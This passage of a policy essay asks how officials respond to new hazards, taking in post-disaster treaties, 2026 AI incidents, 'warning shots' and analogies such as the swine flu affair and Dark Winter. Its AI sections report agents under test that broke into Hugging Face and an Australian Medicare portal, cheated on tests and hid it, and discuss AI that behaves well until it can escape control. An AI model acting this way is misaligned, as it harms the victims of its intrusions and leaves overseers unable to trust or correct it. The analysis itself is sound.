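The Chernobyl treaties also dealt with the easy part of the problem, which was what countries should do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a convention on running reactors safely until 1994. By 2011 the rules on reporting and assistance were in place, and the much harder remaining question was whether to make strict safety standards binding. Switzerland proposed a step in that direction after Fukushima, but met resistance and had to settle for a declaration. Four cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from the others, but if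 it is right, the first international rules after an AI disaster would probably be about reporting incidents rather than preventing them.

A country's strong reaction to a disaster can be a mistake. Germany does not have tsunamis like Japan's, but after Fukushima it immediately closed eight reactors and set a date for closing the rest. The economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues later estimated that replacing nuclear power had cost Germany billions of euros a year, largely through deaths from coal plants' air pollution. Supporters of the closures can point to the risk of an accident and the problem of nuclear waste, but the tsunami had not made Germany's reactors any more dangerous.

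### The AI incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but said it did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and some of the agents had gone beyond the test. It called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026).

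The breach got plenty of attention, but people disagreed about what it meant. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach counts about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over four and a half days, but objects that these "do not make a rogue AI" and asks readers to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. The right policy depends on which was the main fault. If it was a badly secured test, companies need better security, which engineers broadly know how to provide. The remedy for the models' behaviour is much less clear.

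Chris Painter heads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and helped investigate the breach. He described behaviour that is hard to blame on poor security alone. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Painter said that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of this effort.

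OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face breach as an isolated incident. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) summarises a 28 July update in which OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded an earlier break-in, at an Australian government website, but the public did not hear about it until September.

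### What Congress made of it

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September. He sent Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, 16 questions and called the company "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). Hawley also complained that OpenAI had given outside investigators too little information. He wanted to know what would happen if agents got into banks or utilities, and who would be liable (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

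It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the breach. OpenAI had disclosed the breach in July and published a long report in August, but Hawley acted two days after Jacob Coxon's warning went viral. Hawley's letter cited both the incident and the insiders' warnings. The breach may have made the warnings more believable, or the warnings may have given the breach new importance.

Other politicians used the same incident for different purposes. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have immediate access to information about OpenAI's models. OpenAI's spokesperson agreed that the breach was a warning about increasingly capable AI. Congress had a poor record of acting on such agreement. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least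 $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News.

On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Hawley said Altman had declined to attend. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) describes a discussion in which almost everyone took the danger seriously but proposed different remedies. Hawley wanted companies to pay for the damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm said that criminal law usually requires proof of human intent, which is a problem when an AI agent acts on its own. For cases involving injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, he suggested strict liability, which makes a company responsible even if nobody was careless.

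Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, was more concerned about utilities that lack the staff to protect themselves. In his view, AI mostly makes familiar attacks on industrial systems faster and easier. Several senators worried that stricter rules would let China get ahead, though one of them, Ruben Gallego, doubted that Beijing would tolerate rogue agents either.

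In Kingdon's terms, the senators had a problem and a fairly favourable mood, but too many solutions, some of them for a different problem. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent break-ins, but too little reason to prevent a global catastrophe, because of the bankruptcy problem that Wiener described. By early December, Congress had passed none of the proposals.

### Australia goes further

The Australian break-in did less damage than the one at Hugging Face, but it has had a clearer effect on government policy. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI later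 said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Nearly three months after the breach, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible. The email went to an address for public security tips, and staff did not see it until the next day. The prime minister's office found out nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. This was the opposite of Birkland's focusing event, in which everyone learns the news together. The delay became a large part of the scandal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

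Within days, the Australian government was considering laws for 2027 that might require companies to report such breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). In October, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

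On 10 November, after OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model it developed. Albanese conceded that the breach's direct effects had been "minor" but said there might be more serious ones elsewhere, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

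That is a clear case of an official treating a small incident as a sign of something larger. But the Medicare breach probably sped up existing plans more than it led to new ones. The Australian Government already intended to give AI companies a legal duty to build in safety, and it had an AI safety institute that could carry out the testing. Ministers also needed no explanation of why the breach mattered to them, because it had an obvious culprit, a foreign company, and the victim was the government itself.

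The plans are not yet law, and some are vaguer than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the review told the government only to "consider" making reporting mandatory. If Gallagher's homeowners are any guide, it matters whether parliament votes while people still remember the breach. Most of the measures deal with reporting, penalties and testing. They would help with further break-ins, but nobody has shown that they would be enough for a system that people could not stop.

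### Do warning shots work?

At the Senate hearing, Hobbhahn said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" to mean an event short of catastrophe that others take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Many of them expect governments to do little about loss of control until a warning shot happens, and a few openly hope for one.

Loss of control sounds like science fiction to many politicians, and a warning shot gives them an actual incident to ask questions about. It also lets people who were privately worried see that others are worried too. Ranking member Andy Kim and his colleagues on Hawley's subcommittee could question witnesses about events that had already happened, which was not possible a few years earlier.

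One objection is that people will explain the event away. They recognize an event as a warning only if they already have some idea of the danger, and the hurricane studies suggest that people who were already partly persuaded respond most. People may also blame the wrong thing. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, investigators might never find out, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

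Even officials who correctly identify what caused a harm can respond in unhelpful ways. Governments hit by AI hackers will want to defend themselves with AI. Tony Burke, Australia's cybersecurity minister, said in November that the government must be able to use AI to find weaknesses before others do. This is a sensible defense against hackers, but it does not address whether people can control the AI. Armed forces that see a rival use AI effectively have even more reason to build it faster.

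Some sceptics also expect people to get used to AI incidents that worsen gradually. The flood data offer slight evidence against this. In communities that flooded more than once during the period Gallagher studied, insurance sales jumped each time. But homeowners know they can buy insurance after a flood, whereas politicians may well lose interest in rogue AI if repeated hearings produce no solution.

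A more basic objection is that the worst failures might come without warning. An AI system that could defeat human control would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so people might not notice a failure until it was too late to regain control. Hobbhahn told the senators that researchers had already seen a model reason in ways people could not fully understand, and that they had no reliable way to monitor this. Warnings can also go unnoticed or unpublished. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching through billions of past runs, and Kim worried that many other incidents never become public.

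How much should an incident change an official's mind? It depends on how much more likely the incident would be if the larger danger were real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually escape human control. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face had a 90% chance of happening in a world where that is true, and a 60% chance in a world where it isn't, the official should now believe 7%:

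(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

If the breach had only a 10% chance of happening in the safer world, the answer would be 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show what Dubach and Hobbhahn disagree about. People who accept every fact in the investigators' reports will hardly change their minds if they think any capable hacking program in a leaky test would have done the same, but they will be alarmed if they think well-controlled agents would almost never cheat and conceal it.

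A large reaction is also easier to defend when an AI agent acts against its developers' wishes than after a flood. The homeowners in Gallagher's study had decades of flood records, so they had little to learn from one more flood. Officials have almost no record of AI agents acting this way, so they can reasonably give each early case more weight.

The same arithmetic limits what pessimists can consistently argue. If an incident makes them think catastrophe is more likely, a long period without incidents must make them think it is less likely, at least slightly. It is inconsistent to treat breaches as evidence of danger but say that quiet years would prove nothing because dangerous systems hide. Pessimists can avoid this inconsistency by arguing that today's systems still hide poorly and so reveal tendencies that later ones will conceal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description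 because they tried to cover their tracks and failed. On that view, incidents are informative now but will become less so as AI improves, and officials who wait for a clearer warning may be less likely to get one.

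## How analogies supply the missing precedent

Officials with no past case of a hazard often borrow one from a different hazard. They compare a new virus with the 1918 influenza, or AI with the atomic bomb, and reason from what happened then. This is quick and sometimes works well, but people often settle on a comparison before checking how similar the hazards are.

### What a borrowed case provides

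In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued that American leaders used historical analogies for six tasks when reasoning about Vietnam in 1965. Analogies helped them define the situation, judge what was at stake and find a possible remedy. Analogies also helped them judge whether the remedy would succeed, whether it was morally right and what dangers came with it.

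President Johnson's advisers used the Korean War for all six. North Korea had invaded the South in 1950, so they saw Vietnam as another invasion from the north rather than a civil war. They thought the stakes were global because they believed the communist powers were testing American resolve. Sending troops had saved South Korea, so they expected it to work again and thought it was right. They saw the main danger as China joining the war, as it had in Korea. George Ball, a senior diplomat, preferred to compare Vietnam with the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, which suggested that the Americans would lose too, but few of his colleagues agreed.

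Anyone who accepted that Vietnam was another Korea could reach the other five answers with almost no further thought. This makes analogies useful to busy people, but it is also a problem because nobody has to defend the five answers separately.

In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials tempted by an analogy to write down the likenesses and differences between the two cases before discussing what to do. They also wanted officials to list what was known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Neustadt and May hoped such lists would become standard staff practice and slow the "plunge toward action".

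### Reasoning from 1918

In early 1976, influenza spread through Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey. Most of the sick recruits had an ordinary strain, but some had a virus like one found in pigs. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, recalls that blood tests showed about 200 infections with the pig virus. One or two of the men died, and the rest were mildly ill. Harvey Fineberg, who later investigated the affair for the government, told WNYC Studios that one recruit had left his sickbed for a forced march, then collapsed and died.

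Scientists thought the virus was a direct descendant of the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, because survivors of that pandemic had antibodies to it. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the 1918 pandemic caused an estimated 546,000 excess deaths in the United States. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had also pointed out that influenza pandemics came about every 11 years, and the last one had been in 1968.

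Neustadt and May's test would have given officials something like this:

| Like 1918 | Unlike 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus seemed to be related to the 1918 one | Nearly all the known cases were mild |
| It passed from person to person | Nobody had found it spreading outside Fort Dix |
| It killed a healthy young man | He had gone on a forced march while ill |
| Most people under 50 had no immunity | Doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu |

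The lists don't show which entries matter most. The most encouraging evidence was that the illness was mild, but a virus can become more dangerous as it spreads. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were also possible precedents. Both were much less deadly than the 1918 pandemic, so an official who reasoned from 1968 would have expected a bad flu season.

In March David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole country. Both earlier pandemics had spread faster than manufacturers could deliver vaccine, and he didn't want that to happen again. The scientists' doubts got lost as the recommendation moved up through the government. F. David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget director that there was evidence a major epidemic would come that autumn, and that projections showed the virus killing a million Americans. Yet *The Swine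 Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that the experts' private estimates of the chance of any pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%. On 24 March President Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to every American.

Russell Alexander, a public health professor who advised the CDC, asked his colleagues what information would make them change their minds. He suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. Alexander was quiet and didn't press the point, and nobody properly answered him. Neustadt and May later recommended "Alexander's question" as a general test, because it forces people to say which past events they are relying on and why.

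Vaccinations began on 1 October. Health workers vaccinated more than 40 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, in about ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death, in vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Epidemiologists later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died. The pandemic never came. Sencer lost his job, and Neustadt and Fineberg wrote their report for the next health secretary, who had to decide what to do with the leftover vaccine.

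The alarm was false, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. The American population had doubled since 1918, so an equally deadly pandemic would have killed about 1.1 million people. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%, and only one pandemic in ten is as bad as 1918, the expected toll would have been about 2,200 deaths (0.02 × 0.1 × 1.1 million), enough to justify a good deal of precaution. Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the decision on similar grounds in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), saying that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

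The better criticism is that officials treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. In March they had good reason to start making it. By October the southern hemisphere had gone a whole winter without an outbreak of the virus, which should have lowered everyone's estimate of the risk. But officials had not agreed beforehand on what would make them stop, and the president had promised the country a vaccine.

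### Napoleon and the steamship

Perhaps the most famous use of an analogy to convince a policymaker of an unprecedented danger came in October 1939, when the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Roosevelt a letter from Albert Einstein. The letter warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. As the story goes, Roosevelt was not very interested, so Sachs told him how Napoleon had sent away the American inventor Robert Fulton, who had offered him steamships with which to invade England. Roosevelt understood and told an aide that the matter required action.

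The meeting certainly happened, and Roosevelt soon set up a small committee on uranium. The evidence for the Napoleon story is much weaker. It comes mainly from Sachs's own account, given after the war, when Roosevelt and the aide were both dead. Versions of the story also differ on whether Sachs needed one visit or had to come back for breakfast the next day. Sachs may well have told Roosevelt the story, but no one else's account shows that it changed Roosevelt's mind.

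Sachs's story is also doubtful history. Fulton showed a steamboat on the Seine in 1803, but it moved at about walking pace, and it is far from clear that a fleet of such boats could have carried an army across the Channel. Even if Napoleon made a mistake, rulers hear from many inventors, and most of the superweapons they propose don't work. The story could show Roosevelt what he might lose by rejecting a good idea, but he had to rely on the physicists to tell whether this was one.

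### Six precedents for AI

Officials have far more analogies for AI than they had for swine flu. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what effects it has. Each draws attention to different problems. A minister who thinks of AI as a black box will worry about explaining its decisions, while one who thinks of it as a weapon will worry about who else can get it. Maas doesn't think any analogy is simply correct, and he warns that people who settle on one tend to forget that there were others.

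**Nuclear weapons** can serve as a precedent for either restraint or haste. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, a US official compared a proposed channel for reporting AI incidents to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). But members of the same administration had earlier compared the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme (McKenzie, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, 2025).

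Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and the huge data centres that train the most advanced models are somewhat similar, but a finished model is a file that people can copy. The hotline is a poor precedent for loss of control in particular. It let two leaders reassure each other about weapons they each commanded, and a leader who has lost control of an AI system cannot give that reassurance.

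Sputnik, the first satellite, is the usual precedent for a technological race. Its launch in 1957 shocked the American public, though a US admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". Within a year Congress passed a law to fund science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". People who use this comparison generally want the United States to spend more and move faster.

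The space race had a goal everyone could understand. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out that AI companies, by contrast, cannot agree on what "smarter than people" means. The fears of the Sputnik years also led to a false alarm. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, but satellite photographs soon showed that America was ahead.

Many members of Congress prefer to compare AI with social media, which they think they regulated too late. Senator Richard Blumenthal made this argument at a hearing in 2023. They conclude that Congress should act early and make AI companies liable for harm. The extent of that liability may depend on another analogy, between chatbots and search engines. American law partly protects search engines from lawsuits over what other people write, and Maas notes that a chatbot company might get the same protection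 if judges decide that its product resembles a search engine. Social media is a weak precedent for catastrophe, however, because its harms built up over years and Congress can still pass a law about them.

The **tobacco** analogy appeals to people who distrust AI companies, and a 2025 expert report for California's governor also drew on it. Cigarette makers knew more about the dangers than they admitted, so the remedies drawn from the analogy are compulsory disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits. OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach fits this pattern. But on the larger danger, AI companies have done almost the opposite of what tobacco executives did. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his proposals, according to Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI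 amid calls for slowdown* (2026). Another difference is that epidemiologists could settle the argument about smoking by counting deaths among smokers, while there is nothing comparable to count for loss of control.

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The pandemic analogy suggests some practical measures, such as monitoring, quick reporting and preparing before an outbreak, and it gives officials a sense of how fast a small threat can grow. Someone who remembers early 2020 can much more easily grasp Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. But monitoring may work less well on AI than on influenza, because AI agents can deliberately avoid detection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to hide their cheating.

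Finally, some people think AI is best compared with **ordinary industrial technology** such as electricity. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform the economy, leaving time to adapt. They favour making society more resilient over drastic controls on development. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the interviewer made the same comparison to argue against the idea of a race, saying that nobody really won the electricity race.

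The comparison with electricity is a good guide to how slowly hospitals or law firms may change their habits. It is a worse guide to AI laboratories, because AI now does a growing share of the research that improves it, which electricity never did. Treating AI as an ordinary product also leads to rules about what companies sell. Maas objects that such rules can miss dangers that arise during development. The Hugging Face breach is a clear example, since it happened during a company's own tests.

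Officials could draw on more than one of the six analogies. They could take incident reporting from the public health analogy and whistleblower protection from the tobacco one, and argue for each measure separately. This would be slower, but they would not have to believe that AI is like a virus or a cigarette.

### The threat that has precedents

The most influential comparison in Washington is the race with China. Falling behind a rival has many precedents, and officials can easily picture it. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it America's "biggest risk" on AI. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the "superhero" and China as the "supervillain" (Senator Jim Banks's office, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

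President Trump has treated losing the AI race as a greater threat than human extinction. Asked in September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." He thought the United States was about a year ahead but worried that it might not "win AI", which would leave it in "a very bad position" (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). A few days later he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI, wins."

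Trump also relies on a precedent when he dismisses warnings about AI. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that he attributed them to the same people who had predicted doom before. Failed predictions are a fair reason to doubt a forecaster, but they don't show that extinction is impossible.

The case for racing is stronger than Trump's slogans suggest. Advanced AI could give a country a decisive military and economic advantage, and China would not stop seeking it if Americans gave it up. If someone is going to build dangerous systems, it may be better for the builders to answer to courts, voters and a free press. A large lead might also make caution easier, since a country that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be ahead. Bessent has also argued that American laboratories must stay ahead to defend against cyberattacks that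 use Chinese models.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, gave the main reply in letters to three Chinese AI companies in September. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Bernie Sanders kept the comparison to a race but said the drivers were heading for a cliff and should hit the brakes.

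Despite Khanna's point, racing could still be the better gamble if loss of control is unlikely enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of losing control by 2 points. Racing is then worthwhile if domination would be more than a tenth as bad as loss of control. Both sides would have to estimate these quantities. We can use history to some extent to estimate the 20 points and how bad domination would be, but it is almost no help in estimating the 2 points. Anyone who leaves that figure out because nobody can calculate it is in effect assuming that racing adds no risk of losing control.

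Even the familiar threat is hard to measure. In January 2026 one China specialist estimated that Chinese companies matched the best new American models after six to 18 months, while the head of Google DeepMind said China was six months behind (PolitiFact, *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*). Estimates of the gap depend partly on what counts as AI progress. How far China would refuse to cooperate is also unclear. The three companies had ignored Khanna's earlier request to join a slowdown, but their silence towards an American congressman is weak evidence about the Chinese government. Xi said at the White House that AI should always be "under human control".

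In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement closely follows a nuclear precedent from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers a government handing a decision to a machine, but not a system escaping from a company's test, which is closer to what happened in 2026.

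### Do analogies change decisions?

People who mention an analogy weren't necessarily influenced by it. A politician who already wants to outspend China, for example, will find Sputnik a convenient comparison. Some people also have a financial reason to make the comparison. In 2025 Axios observed that much of the talk about beating China was coming from the AI industry.

Khong answers this objection by pointing to how Johnson's advisers chose to fight in Vietnam. They increased the bombing gradually and sent ground troops, but turned down the much heavier air attacks that some generals wanted. Their fear of repeating China's entry into the Korean War explains this restraint. If they had only wanted an excuse to fight, almost any story about standing up to aggressors would have served, but it would not explain why they held back. They also used the analogy in private, where they had less need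 to impress anyone. Still, Johnson had other reasons to avoid a bigger war, including his plans for social programmes at home, so this case alone cannot prove that the analogy shaped the decision.

Experiments can show more clearly whether an analogy shapes a decision or only justifies it afterwards. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had students decide how the United States should respond to an imaginary foreign crisis. He varied details that should not have mattered, such as whether refugees fled in boxcars, as in the Second World War, or in small boats, as after Vietnam. Students given the Second World War details favoured stronger intervention but did not rate the crisis as more similar to that war, so they were apparently unaware that the details had influenced them.

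A single metaphor seems to have only a modest effect. Maas describes a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing, but most of those who read "virus" recommended it too. Another group failed to find the effect in 2014, and the original researchers found it again a year later with a revised experiment.

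Evidence from real politicians gives less support to the idea that analogies cause decisions. Andrew Taylor and John Rourke studied the congressional debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when supporters of the war talked about Munich and opponents about Vietnam. They concluded that party and ideology explained the votes better than the analogies did, and that members mostly used the analogies to justify positions they already held. Members of Congress had known for months that the vote was coming and had party leaders to follow. The swine flu officials had a few weeks, no party line on influenza and one terrifying example that everyone knew. An analogy probably has much more influence in those conditions. Many politicians were in a similar position on loss of control before September 2026. As the parties settle on their own views of AI, new comparisons will probably change fewer minds.

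## How films, exercises and demonstrations stand in for experience

Analogies depend on a similar past case, and some hazards have none that is close enough. Officials can instead simulate the disaster, in a tabletop exercise or on screen, to see what goes wrong.

The social scientists Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff use the term "enactment" for imagining an event and working out what it would do to real people and buildings. They treat this as a different way of knowing about danger from relying on past records, as an insurer does when using the number of houses that burned in earlier years to estimate how many will burn next year. Collier (2008), in *Enacting catastrophe*, traces enactment to American civil defence planners of the late 1940s, who had to prepare cities for nuclear attack but had no series of such attacks to average. They could instead list what a city contained, choose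 a bomb and a target, and estimate the damage at each distance. Natural hazard modellers adopted enactment in the 1960s and 1970s, and terrorism analysts did later.

Enacting a catastrophe can show what would happen if it occurred. For example, a planner's map could show how many hospital beds would survive a bomb on Chicago, but not whether anyone would drop one.

In the late 1990s, campaigners for better defences against biological weapons kept warning what an attack could do, but few officials felt any urgency. Lakoff argues in *Unprepared* that this was because defence strategists thought of disease as natural and because a mass biological attack had never happened. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and now ran a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, himself thought an attack unlikely, but he feared smallpox because it spreads between people and few Americans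 were still immune. Since describing an attack had not worked, his colleagues arranged for some influential people to take part in a simulated one.

### Dark Winter

The Dark Winter exercise took place at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Twelve current and former senior officials played the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. Unlike RAND's political games of the 1960s, the exercise had no team playing the enemy, and the players' only opponent was the epidemic.

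In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox in shopping malls in three cities and infect 3,000 people. The players knew only that Oklahoma had about 20 confirmed cases, other states had suspected ones, and the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) reports that at their first meeting they decided to tell the public everything, vaccinate patients' contacts and emergency workers, and set some doses aside for the armed forces. Six days later, there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 1.25 million doses left. By the thirteenth day there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had run out. Advisers put the worst case at 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

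Much of the argument was about who was in charge. Keating refused to let the president "make our states leper colonies". When a governor objected to federal control of the National Guard, the attorney general replied that the question "got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865. Mock news broadcasts attacked the government's response and showed dying patients.

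No decision by the players could have averted the disaster. According to Lakoff, the designers examined 34 European outbreaks and used the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, not because it was the most likely rate. The players learned nothing about the chance of an attack, but they still came away shaken. Nunn told Congress that in 24 years on the Armed Services Committee he had seen plans for almost every kind of threat, and this one fitted none of the categories.

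### What Dark Winter changed

Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school where the exercise's designers later worked, credits the exercise with a dramatic effect. Tara O'Toole, one of the designers, helped brief Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001, and the government ordered new smallpox vaccine within the week. The country eventually had 300 million doses.

The claim is hard to assess because that briefing came just after the attacks of 11 September, and letters containing anthrax followed within weeks. Even according to Pitt Med, most people who had heard about Dark Winter before the attacks were not terribly alarmed, since it was only a simulation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* also mentions that the government had contracted for 40 million doses before the exercise. Most likely, the real attacks frightened the government and Dark Winter influenced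 what it bought. In Kingdon's terms, the exercise defined the problem clearly just before the policy window opened.

The link between Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccination programme of December 2002 is weaker. The programme aimed to vaccinate about 10 million people in phases, whereas the government's advisory committee had wanted to vaccinate up to 20,000 emergency workers. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had cited Dark Winter several times, and Cheney reportedly favoured vaccinating widely. But the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) found little information about how the most senior officials reached their decision, and many health workers suspected that it was connected to the coming war in Iraq. Henderson, whose centre had helped to create the exercise, opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine could be dangerous. Only about 40,000 civilians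 took part. The Institute of Medicine explains that health workers could see the vaccine's risks but had no cases of smallpox to weigh against them.

### A disaster made to order

Epidemiologists objected most to the assumption that each patient would infect ten others. Michael Lane, a former director of the American smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became contagious only once they had symptoms, and by then most were too ill to leave their beds. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, told Senator Carl Levin that the assumptions were "much, much worse than would have been the case". Levin repeated this, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tara Jeanne O'Toole to Be Under Secretary* (2009), when he opposed O'Toole's appointment to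 a senior government post, but the Senate confirmed her.

The infection rate matters because it compounds. If 3,000 people each infect ten others, and each newly infected group does the same for two more rounds, the last group contains 3 million people. At three infections each, it contains 81,000. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) calculated what would happen if ten people caught smallpox and nobody intervened. After 90 days there would be 214 cases if each patient infected 1.5 others, and 4,478 if each infected three.

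Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, complains that the players never heard why the Yugoslav outbreak was so bad. Kosovo had 5% of the country's people and 71% of the cases. Its clinics were poor, and some surveys found that as many as 30% of its people were unvaccinated. Even there the disease spread haphazardly, and the man who brought it home infected none of the 37 passengers on his bus. Barrett also notes that the briefings strongly implied that Iraq was behind the attack, so players who came to learn about an epidemic also practised blaming a particular country for it. Less than two years later, the United States invaded Iraq in the mistaken belief that it had biological weapons.

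The designers said in their defence that they never meant their numbers as predictions. This is reasonable for an exercise meant to find weak points, since a mild outbreak might not have exposed any. Smallpox has also occasionally spread very easily. In 1970 a patient in a German hospital infected 19 people, one of whom had only walked briefly into the lobby. But senators and vice presidents who saw the video could easily take a million deaths as a forecast. They would have needed to know which findings depended on the rate of spread. The governors and the president would probably have quarrelled in a slower epidemic too, but the vaccine might well not have run out. A later smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, assumed three infections per patient, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*.

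### Presidents and their films

Ordinary fiction sometimes has a similar effect without anyone planning it. The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's reaction to *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later he described the plot to a group of congressmen and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Vessey looked into it and told Reagan the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months after watching the film, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

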